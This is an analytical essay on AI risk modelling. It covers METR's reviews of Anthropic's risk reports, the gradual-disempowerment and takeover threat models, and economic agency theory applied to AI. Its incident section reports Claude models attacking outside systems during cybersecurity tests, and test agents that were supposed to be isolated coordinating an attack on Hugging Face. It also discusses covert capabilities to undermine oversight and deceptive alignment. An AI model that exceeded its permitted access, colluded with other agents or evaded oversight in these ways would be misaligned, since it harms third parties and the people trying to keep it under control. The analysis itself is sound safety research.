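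METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led METR to drop objections or treat them as less serious. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. This mostly reassured METR, but Anthropic's report doesn't include the exchange, so other readers can't use the answer when they assess the report. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a sabotage test, which had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

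Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about a model called Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and clarified the domain of validity of certain passages three days later. It amended two sections to make clear that these passages concerned only risks from failures similar to those it had found in this model, not all future alignment risks. The changelog at the front makes the correction easy to find, but anyone who read only the first version could have taken the passages to cover far more.

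### Faster research without full automation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers sabotage and adds a separate threat model in which AI systems automate research and development. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, progress might become too fast for anyone to keep it safe. Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

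METR objected that this argument did not account for how AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. Such acceleration could contribute to the same danger, so showing that a model can't replace researchers doesn't show that the danger is small.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly. People still have to do the rest, so research isn't automated, but the project is now ten times as fast. If AI could do only half the work, the project would still be twice as fast. Real projects would speed up less if they also had to wait for computers or physical experiments. In a model with only two states, "automated" and "not automated", all of these cases are "not automated". Having only two states is a structural assumption, and better evidence that people are still needed can't correct it.

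METR also questioned Anthropic's reliance on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

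METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR also reviewed the revisions Anthropic planned in response, and in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it still did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Months of experience with a model can make up for a weak argument about it, but a developer doesn't have that experience when deciding whether to release a new model.

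Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, does consider partial automation. Its threshold, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automated AI research. In the example above, that would happen when AI did half the work. Anthropic describes the threshold as a possible early warning of a much faster transition, in which the effective scale of AI development would grow by a thousand to ten billion times within a year.

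According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The August report also includes a test of whether AI can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a system able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This gives readers a score to track, which the February survey did not.

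Anthropic was nonetheless less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports. The reason, quoted in Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), is that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". METR had warned in October 2025 that Anthropic would need harder and more realistic tests to rule out an ability to carry out long tasks.

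### The formula in the August 2026 report

The August report covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It assesses only present models, including Model 2, but it includes the ways they could make future models misaligned. Its threat model for misalignment excludes honest mistakes and careless code.

For misalignment, Anthropic wrote its argument as a sum. The risk within the listed pathways has three parts. One comes from misalignment that people already have reason to think exists. Another comes from unknown misalignment that would show up across a broad range of situations, and the last from unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow conditions which testing might miss. Each part is a product:

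risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

This is true by definition, so critics can only dispute the claims about the individual factors. The most important is Claim 1, that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving signs. As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic thus identifies a critical assumption and what depends on it, much as METR had asked in 2025.

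Anthropic gives levels of risk in words, so this example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much Claim 1 matters. Suppose that the probability of unknown, widespread misalignment is 1%, and that half of the resulting harm would go unprevented. If Claim 1 is false and models do have strong covert capabilities, finding no sign of misalignment is less reassuring, so the probability might be 10%. The same capabilities would make the harm harder to stop, so the unprevented share might be 90%. Together, these changes make the risk 18 times as high, compared with 10 times if only the probability changed and 1.8 times if only the share did.

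Anthropic also has to deal with risks outside this sum. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger. Thezvi disagrees because Anthropic chose the eight dangers and then prepared for them. Success against them would be better evidence about unexpected dangers if Anthropic had designed its safeguards without knowing the list.

Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low. Anthropic also rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in February, but thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Thezvi points out an inconsistency here that readers can find without knowing anything about AI. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it can't be very low if the risk from deliberately created misalignment alone is low.

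Excluding honest mistakes is also open to dispute. Thezvi thinks AI systems did most of the harm in a recent series of failures at OpenAI incidentally, while pursuing other ends. An author may leave such harm out of a threat model for misalignment, but should then not present the result as the full risk from AI systems acting on their own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the policy behind the August report, has rules for choosing outside reviewers and deciding their access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, can request an outside review. Thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested one for this report and thinks it should next time.

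### Test environments that were not isolated

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

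Anthropic found these three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

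In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. As far as anyone knows, there was still no major incident during those weeks of public use, since the January incident involved an unfinished version in a test. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, so a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seemed in March. In October 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because this would make arguments from their absence more convincing.

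Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July, it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly stated in its chain of thought. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. METR had questioned this kind of inference in its checklist the year before.

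METR had worried about models that recognise a test and behave well because of it. Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model did roughly the opposite. They mistook a real environment for a simulation, or claimed to, and attacked outside systems. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack. Anthropic says its pre-release tests had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted targets, an omission from the alignment assessment that came to light only through the incidents.

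OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face the same month, also during a cybersecurity test. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A threat model that assumed those agents were independent would have been wrong. If 700 isolated agents each have a small chance of attempting an attack, their attempts should mostly be scattered, but agents that communicate can all join the same attack.

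No published account appears to trace either company's incidents to an isolation assumption declared in a risk report. The closest link is in Anthropic's August report, which cites recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for raising its misalignment rating to "low". The incidents made Anthropic less confident in its overall conclusion, but they don't show that a particular written assumption failed.

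A related assumption is that a safeguard is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report. Anthropic's automatic filters, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on some contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Thezvi notes that Anthropic also retrospectively raised a February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The change is in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, so it is probably connected to the inactive filters.

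Isolation and working safeguards are easy to leave out of a declaration because they seem like facts about the equipment. An entry for isolation could begin "Every test environment that we describe as offline is offline." It would then give the date and result of the last attempt to connect from inside each environment as evidence, and the assumption would be dropped if any attempt succeeded. To fill in that entry, someone would have had to try the connection, which might have exposed the misconfiguration before Claude found it.

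## The objection that a simplified model cannot describe the whole

An author could declare and test every assumption in a threat model, pass an outside review, and still have described only one route to harm. Some critics think this is the real weakness of simplified models. They argue that the danger may come from how the parts of society affect one another, that a model that included all those effects may be impossible to solve, and that authors pass off a model of one part as a model of the whole.

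### Harm that comes from the connections

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* view, a very powerful AI causes it abruptly, as in the single-AI model. On the *accumulative* view, smaller disruptions from AI build up and weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

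Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative view with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. She calls this a "perfect storm", a combination of events that people could have managed one at a time. To analyse it, she traces how a disturbance starts, spreads through connected systems, grows through feedback and pushes the whole system past a threshold. In one feedback loop, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

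An invented example shows how separate models can miss the combined effect of several harms. Suppose a country can absorb any shock smaller than its reserve of 10 units, and that disinformation, job losses and cyberattacks each use up 3 units. Then a financial crisis of 5 units strikes. The country survives if it has suffered only one of the three harms, because it has 7 units left, but not if it has suffered two, because it has only 4. Three modellers who each studied one harm alone would all correctly report that the country survives, and better data on any one harm wouldn't reveal the problem.

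Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without a crisis. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in those roles, the systems will no longer depend on them, and people's ability to steer will weaken too. They compare the result to "rentier" states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

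If governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, some remedies for job losses can backfire. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can afford to live again, but they now depend on the government's payments while the government no longer needs their taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them. A modeller who looked only at household incomes would miss this and call the policy a success.

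The parts can be harmful on their own. Kasirzadeh's disruptions do real damage, and Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human interests independently. They come closest to calling the parts harmless when they warn that systems may "continue to function as requested locally" while civilisation's overall incentives become detached from human welfare. The objection depends only on the weaker claim that modelling the parts separately understates the combined danger.

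Broad accounts also leave things out. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both papers include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects that conflict would change its course. He also thinks they neglect how people's beliefs shape events. For example, customers who wrongly believe that their bank is failing may all withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

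This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also describe a feedback loop in which people who expect AI to take over a task stop learning how to do it, which makes the takeover more likely. But both papers argue in words, so a reader can't work out from either how strong the resistance would have to be to succeed.

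Turning such an account into a diagram means simplifying it again. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as non-linear and says that no single agent or event causes it. Its flowchart, however, follows the economic part, in which AI becomes capable, spreads, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. That makes the argument easier to check, but someone who read only the chart would not learn how a government's remedy could backfire.

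### Too rich to solve

Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model detailed enough to be relevant to the argument for extinction risk may be too complex to solve. Researchers could run experiments instead, but these might require building increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the argument is right. Although their analysis concerns AI agents with unintended goals, they expect systemic risks to be extremely hard to study formally as well.

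They suggest this as a possibility but don't prove it. None of the examples they use to compare their conditions can be solved in their sense. But they contrived many of those examples to show that one condition can hold without another, and weren't looking for the simplest model that meets them all.

Biologists have long had a similar problem. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) imagined a faithful model of several species that compete and evolve in a changing environment. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the time couldn't solve the equations, and even if they could, nobody would have been able to interpret the solution. Faster computers have since helped solve the equations, but they haven't helped measure the quantities or understand the answer.

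Levins concluded that biologists have to simplify, and that they can't maximise generality, realism and precision at once. He preferred to give up precision and predict only that one quantity would be larger than another. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) revisits a dispute over whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Either way, a threat modeller can make the same choice as Levins and ask whether a policy raises or lowers the risk instead of how large the risk is. But while a biologist can check a prediction against real animals, nobody can check a prediction of human extinction in time to use the result.

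Splitting the question into independent parts, the solution that Kovarik and colleagues allow, doesn't help if the parts affect one another as described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. The difficulty then returns when someone has to put the answers back together.

### A narrow model with a broad headline

In 2026, Jan Kulveit, co-lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, criticised the way economists model a world with AGI. He thinks their mathematics is usually right, but that the hard part is choosing a few quantities to represent the whole world. He also thinks AI may break assumptions so basic that economists never state them, such as that all consumers are human.

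Kulveit sees two sound ways to respond. An author can *broaden the view* by following up every consideration that could reverse the result. For example, if a forecast depends on property rights, the author has to ask who will enforce them, which means considering governments and military technology. Or the author can *narrow the view* by modelling one part of the world, marking all the assumptions and working hard to specify where the model applies. Kulveit thinks forecasts and policy advice require the broad view, while a narrow model can help people understand one mechanism.

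The objection is to narrow work presented as broad. Authors rarely do this openly. A paper's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but summaries, blog posts and tweets spread the conclusion without them. When someone challenges the broad claim, its defenders can defend the mathematics instead, which nobody disputed.

To show how much this matters, Kulveit imagines an analysis that ignores ten considerations, each of which could reverse its result. Each has a 60% chance of going the way the author assumed. The chance that all ten do is

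0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

This calculation is right only if the author's ten assumptions are independent, and whether assumptions about AI hold often depends on a common cause, as with the steps in the example of careless and careful worlds. Suppose that governments are equally likely to handle AI well or badly. If they handle it well, each assumption has a 90% chance of holding, and if they handle it badly, each has a 30% chance. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, but all ten now hold in about 17% of cases, nearly 30 times as often as if they were independent.

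Even with independence, the analysis could reach the right conclusion in far more than 0.6% of cases. Suppose that it answers a yes-or-no question and that each failed assumption reverses the answer. Two failures then cancel out, so the answer is right whenever an even number of assumptions fail. The probability of that is

½ × (1 + 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 50%.

Kulveit's practical conclusion still holds, because an answer that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. The 0.6% would be the chance of a correct answer only if any single failure made the answer wrong. In that case the analysis would be very useful, because readers could believe the opposite and be right 99.4% of the time.

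His calculation is a good reason to count the considerations that an analysis assumes away. But it applies only to the ones that could reverse the result, and a critic still has to show which ones could.

### Naming what is missing

Every model omits something, including any model the critic might prefer. Critics should therefore follow the same rule as authors who declare their omissions, by naming what is missing and explaining how including it would change the answer.

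Levins (2006), in *Strategies of abstraction*, suggests that modellers ask "where is the rest of the world?" He uses a single equation to describe fruit flies dying in a bottle, with a fixed share of the survivors dying in each period. The rest of the world enters through that share, which depends on the flies' size, their genes and the temperatures they have already lived through. In the single-AI model, it enters through the 25% chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, which reflects everything that governments, the public and other companies might do to stop the system. A critic who expects AI to have weakened society by then can say how much higher the 25% should be. Doubling it would raise the model's result from 5% to 10%.

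Levins also explains how pesticides can increase the number of pests. A spray that kills both a pest and its predator harms the predator twice, by poisoning it and by reducing its food. The pest is poisoned too but has fewer enemies, so its numbers may rise or fall. A laboratory test on the pest alone could be perfectly accurate and still lead a farmer to make the infestation worse. Someone can point this out without a complete model of the field, by naming the predator and explaining why it might reverse the result.

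Levins advises starting with a problem that is too big and then reducing it, because people who start with one too small may never expand it enough. A threat modeller could follow this advice by using both of Kulveit's approaches in turn, first looking widely for considerations that could reverse the answer, then building a narrow model of one mechanism and listing the considerations it leaves out.

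### Several models with different faults

Another reply is that no single model has to describe the whole. In his 1966 paper, Levins recommends treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they still agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. As he puts it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." In *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), the philosopher Michael Weisberg interprets Levins's whole paper as a justification for using multiple idealised models.

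Levins's main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they can live in a wide range of conditions. Two of his models support the claim, one with a few distinct environments and one with a continuous range of them. Both ignore genetics and assume that evolution moves populations towards whatever works best, so he built a third model with a simple genetic system, which also supported the claim.

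Levins also shows how models can agree because they share a fault. His example is the claim that a species able to grow faster will have a smaller average population. He says this follows both from a standard equation for one species with limited resources and from a model of many predators and prey. But in both models, a higher growth rate has the unintended effect of making the population crash faster when it is too large. The result can reverse if the first model also includes predators that kill a fixed share of the population. For instance, if there is room for 1,000 animals and predators kill 10% of the population a year, a species with a maximum growth rate of 20% a year settles at 500 animals, while one with a maximum of 50% settles at 800.

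Scholars dispute how much it proves when models agree. Orzack and Sober (1993) criticised Levins's approach in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. Anya Plutynski's reply, *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, argues that comparing models in that field is a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins never proposed it as a guarantee of truth. Threat modellers should claim even less for it, because they have so few observations that could reveal a fault their models share.

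The accounts of interacting harms are a good test case. Bales says that his polycrisis paper and Kasirzadeh's strengthen each other because they use different framings and evidence. Kulveit and colleagues add a third account with a different mechanism. The agreement among the three suggests that the danger doesn't depend on one author's choice of harms. But all three concentrate on feedback that makes matters worse, and Bales says openly that he chose to. Their agreement is very little evidence about whether regulation or public resistance would stop the process, because none of the three was designed to study that. Studying it would require a model in which regulation or resistance can succeed.

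### Adding up separate risks

An author with good models of several routes to harm still has to combine their results. Suppose that one model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe through an AI takeover and another gives a 10% chance of catastrophe through social breakdown. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the two are related:

- If the two models describe the same events under different names, the total is 10%.
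- If the two catastrophes are independent, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.
- If they can't both happen, for example because each model gives the chance that its own catastrophe comes first, the total is 20%.

The total can't be more than 20% if each estimate already allows for the other danger. But people often estimate one danger as if the other didn't exist, and then the total can be much higher. Bales gives a reason to expect other crises to make takeover more likely. In a society with many interacting crises, AI systems may already hold a lot of power on behalf of a few people, so the systems would need less skill to seize the rest. Such a society would also be worse at recognising a takeover attempt and agreeing on how to stop it.

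To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a severe social crisis has a 40% chance of happening and that a quarter of such crises lead to catastrophe by themselves. That gives the 10% for social breakdown. The takeover model assumed a stable society. If a crisis raises the chance of a takeover from 10% to 30%, the total is

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.70) = 0.06 + 0.19 = 0.25, or 25%.

A crisis could also make a takeover less likely. Bales mentions that crises might make people more wary of AI, although he doubts that this would leave them better off overall. If a crisis cut the chance of a takeover to 2%, the total risk would be about 17%, less than if the two dangers were independent.

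The same problem arises when a developer assesses a list of pathways one at a time, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. Suppose that each of eight pathways had a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe. The total would be 7.7% if they were independent and 8% if no two could happen together, so the choice between those assumptions hardly matters. It matters much more whether one pathway leads to others. For example, an AI system that poisoned its successors' training data could make every other kind of sabotage more likely.

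Modellers can include such effects by nesting models, as Levins suggests, instead of building one enormous model. One model then explains a quantity that another takes as given. For example, the social breakdown model could supply the condition of society, which the takeover model takes as given. This works only if each author states what an estimate assumes about the other dangers. "A 10% chance of takeover" could mean several things, so another modeller needs a fuller estimate, such as "a 10% chance of takeover in a society as stable as today's".

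### When the objection defeats a model

Once a critic has named a missing factor and said how it would change the answer, the author should add it to the model, even crudely. If the conclusion holds under every plausible version of the factor, the objection fails. If it doesn't, and the factor is present within the model's domain of validity, the objection defeats the claim. If the factor is absent there, and readers can tell which cases fall outside that domain, the objection only limits where the claim applies.

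An omission can invalidate one claim based on a model without affecting another. The table shows this for the single-AI model, supposing that its three probabilities were well-supported estimates.

| Claim | What the critic says is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI with an unintended goal could cause a catastrophe. | Gradual disempowerment | The claim survives, because a second route doesn't close the first. |
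| If one company is far ahead and nobody changes its system's goal in time, the chance of catastrophe from a takeover is 5%. | Damage that AI has already done to society's ability to resist | The objection limits the claim to societies as resilient as the 25% assumes. |
| The total risk from AI is at least 5%. | Gradual disempowerment | The claim survives unless disempowerment somehow makes a takeover less likely. A missing safeguard could defeat it. |
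| The total risk from AI is at most 5%. | Gradual disempowerment | The objection defeats the claim unless the author can show that this route adds nothing. |

A claim that the total risk is low is the hardest to defend with a simplified model, because the author has to account for every important route to harm and how those routes affect one another. Someone warning of a single danger needs to show only one route that works. An author who can neither add a factor the model omits nor say when that factor is absent should withdraw the risk estimate and claim only that the conclusion follows from the model's assumptions.

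## What is lost when the method is borrowed from economics

Economists have long reasoned from assumptions they know to be false. People who model the dangers of AI borrow both economists' models and economists' reasons for trusting them. Those reasons come mostly from subjects with plenty of data, such as prices and employment.

### Two defences of unrealistic models

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of simplifying assumptions in economics in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that economists should judge a model by how well it predicts what they want to explain, however unrealistic its assumptions are. In one of his examples, an observer can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by supposing that the player calculates every angle and collision, although he doesn't. Similarly, firms may behave as if their managers calculated the most profitable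 price.

An observer can test Friedman's supposition that a billiard player shoots as if he did the mathematics, because the player takes thousands of shots. But its success on a level table doesn't show what would happen if someone tilted the table. A player who really did the mathematics would adjust at once, while one who had learnt by practice would probably miss. To predict the first shot on the tilted table, the observer has to know how the player actually chooses his shots, which Friedman thought unnecessary.

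Rodrik wants economists to keep many models and use evidence to choose the one that fits the setting. He doesn't expect any one model to predict well everywhere, and economists rarely reject one for good, because a model that fails in one place may work in another. For example, Rodrik says that models of rational, forward-looking people in smoothly working markets became largely irrelevant after the 2008 financial crisis, while older Keynesian models, in which too little spending causes unemployment, became useful again. A review that Hansen (2016) quotes calls Rodrik's approach a more sophisticated version of Friedman's, because Rodrik accepts unrealistic assumptions in general but wants economists to correct the critical ones.

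In his slides *What Kind of (Social) Science Is Economics?* (2014), Rodrik asks what happens when a country opens to foreign capital. If its firms have good projects but can't borrow enough, the new money raises investment. If they have few profitable projects, the money does little to help them. It also pushes up the exchange rate, which makes exports less profitable and can reduce investment. He lists four checks for choosing between models like these two. The table applies them to his example and then to the single-AI model.

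| What to check | Opening a country to foreign capital | A takeover by an AI with an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical assumptions | Do firms lack money, or projects worth spending it on? | Does retraining leave a system's goal unchanged? Researchers can test this on present systems. |
| Mechanisms | Does the exchange rate rise when capital flows in? | Do systems with an unintended goal try to get more resources? Researchers can test this in isolated environments. |
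| Conclusions | Does investment rise after a country opens? | Does the system take over? Nobody may test this. |
| Incidental implications | Does investment respond to other money from abroad, such as aid? | Do systems also pursue unintended goals in small, harmless matters? Developers can look for this in everyday use. |

Waiting to see whether a takeover happens is a poor test of a threat model's conclusion. Suppose one model gives a takeover a 5% chance per decade, another gives it 0.5%, and someone thinks the two models are equally likely to be right. After a decade without a takeover, this person should give the first model a 49% chance of being right and the second 51%. Even after a century without one, the probabilities would be only 39% and 61%. Only a takeover would be strong evidence for the 5% model.

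The other checks are still worth making, but they test present systems, so the author has to argue that the results will hold for more capable ones. Friedman's defence does not help with that argument, and Rodrik's helps only if we can tell which setting the future will resemble.

### Why Hanson expects modest losses from AI agents

Agency theory seems to be the part of economics closest to the problem of controlling AI. It studies a *principal* who gets an *agent* to do something but can't see everything the agent knows and does. An *agency rent* is the extra amount an agent earns because of what the principal can't see.

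*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the theory with a gold mine. The mine yields $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if he doesn't. Hard work raises his chance of finding it from one third to two thirds. Suppose he would work hard for $30, an invented figure, if the owner could watch him. She can see only the result, so she has to offer a bonus for gold. Hard work adds a one-in-three chance of earning the bonus, so the bonus has to be at least $90 to make up for $30 of effort.

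The miner then expects to receive two thirds of $90, or $60, and half of that is agency rent. The owner expects a profit of $1,440. She would make $1,470 if she could watch him, and $1,000 if she paid nothing and he didn't work hard. The rent is only 2% of the mine's expected output.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that agency problems with AI should be similarly limited. He argues this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that replies to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano fears that AI will become much better at pursuing what people can measure, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, than what they care about. He also fears that AI systems that seek influence will keep gaining it until people lose control.

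Hanson takes this to mean that agents' rents and failures will grow so much that people end up far worse off than before they had AI. He expects the losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of what agents do instead. Economists have found many things that make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate. But Hanson says they haven't found that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are still "limited and modest".

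He also asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse as the available advisers become more capable. He therefore puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is different.

### Losses outside the model and actions nobody foresaw

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario involved enormous agency rents. He said it didn't, and that ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich and a powerful competitor to people. The main loss would come later, when the systems used their wealth to influence the future or fight over resources. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, which is very bad for the employer but isn't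 counted in agency rents.

Even modest rents could matter. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. AI systems earn rents of 2 units and save them all, while people save only 1 of the remaining 98. Rents of 2% of output would not alarm an economist who studied only the rents, yet the AI systems acquire two thirds of each year's new wealth.

The other scenario Carlier and Davidson consider is an accident, in which a very capable AI pursues a badly specified goal in a way its makers never imagined. Agency theory ought to apply here, since the agent does the damage while carrying out its task, but in the vast majority of agency models the principal knows every action open to the agent. Because that assumption rules out the accident, these models are no evidence that it won't happen.

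In the gold mine example, suppose the miner knows a chemical that always brings out the gold without effort but poisons the owner's water supply. He can expect $90 from using it, compared with $60 minus $30 of effort from working hard. The owner, who has never heard of the chemical, has in effect paid him to use it. This disaster follows immediately if the model includes the chemical, and the 2% rent follows if it doesn't, but neither calculation helps anyone find out whether such a chemical exists.

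Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a similar example, in which an AI cuts carbon dioxide emissions through a deadly chemical reaction. The example is loosely based on one in a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Garrett suggested that economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate. He also warned against concluding from the literature that such perverse outcomes can't happen.

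Carlier and Davidson then looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, as people would be when dealing with a superintelligent AI. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers. Economists usually study the opposite case, such as a large company exploiting its customers' mistakes. So the literature Hanson cites hardly covers his own example of the child monarch. Carlier and Davidson don't describe how they searched, as one reader complained, and they may have missed some papers, but two is very few in a field where Hanson counted 234,000 papers containing the keyword "principal-agent".

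Small changes to an agency model can also change its result. If the miner could pay the owner $30 in advance for the job, he would still be willing to work hard for the $90 bonus, but his rent would disappear. After a reader pointed out a standard model with no rents, Carlier and Davidson changed their claim from saying that agents *will* earn rents to saying that AI agents *could* earn them.

Most agency models also include courts that enforce every contract. Carlier and Davidson think this is less of a problem, because people who couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would soon notice and stop using the systems. A reader replied that people might not notice until one of the systems was too powerful to stop, or might keep using AI because its benefits outweighed the losses they could see.

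### Hanson's answer

Hanson objected to Carlier and Davidson's description of his view. He had said only that those who think AI is different should have to argue for it, not that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. He also complained that economic theory has been criticized thousands of times for using doubtful assumptions on which its conclusions depend, and that anyone could say the same of any theory in any field. As for surprises, he noted that human principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. If economists' models failed to explain many real agency problems for this reason, there would be plenty of room for better models. These could be useful even if their conclusions followed directly from their assumptions, as they do with supply and demand.

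Hanson is right that "the results depend on the assumptions" is not an objection by itself, since it is true of every model. But Carlier and Davidson name a particular assumption, that the principal knows all the agent's options, and explain how dropping it could turn a modest loss into a catastrophe. Another reader made the fair general point that we have more reason to trust physicists' simplifications than economists', because physicists have sent probes to distant planets.

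In a separate exchange, Hanson said that economists do have models with less rational principals and perfectly rational agents, and that the added rents in them aren't huge. A reader asked which models he meant and checked three papers he linked to. According to the reader, the agent was the less rational party in some, and both sides were equally limited in the others. So nobody in the exchange had produced a model that tested Hanson's claim. This doesn't show that a smarter agent would be more dangerous, but because hardly anyone has studied the question, the absence of such a finding is only weak evidence against it.

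### Agency models of AI systems that people already use

Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic about agency theory, partly because they apply it to a more ordinary situation. In their main case, a supervising AI divides a task among other AI systems and combines their answers. Each system sees material the supervisor doesn't, and a supervisor that read all of it would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

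Economists arguably already have names for the ways an AI could deceive its principal. Secretly working against instructions after deployment is *moral hazard*, the problem of hidden actions. Pretending to share the developer's aims in order to be deployed is *adverse selection*, the problem of hidden information. The distinction is useful for choosing safeguards, because better monitoring is a common remedy for moral hazard, while adverse selection calls for better screening before deployment.

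Rauba and colleagues defend the rational agent as a deliberate simplification. They think it may suit AI systems better than people, since developers train AI systems to optimise an objective. But they concede that nobody has properly defined what a contract with an AI would be. This gap is serious because a developer who fears that a system has an unintended goal doesn't know what to offer it, whereas the mine owner knows the miner wants money and can offer a bonus. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages, but this works only if the system wants more computing power, and providing it could make a dangerous system more capable.

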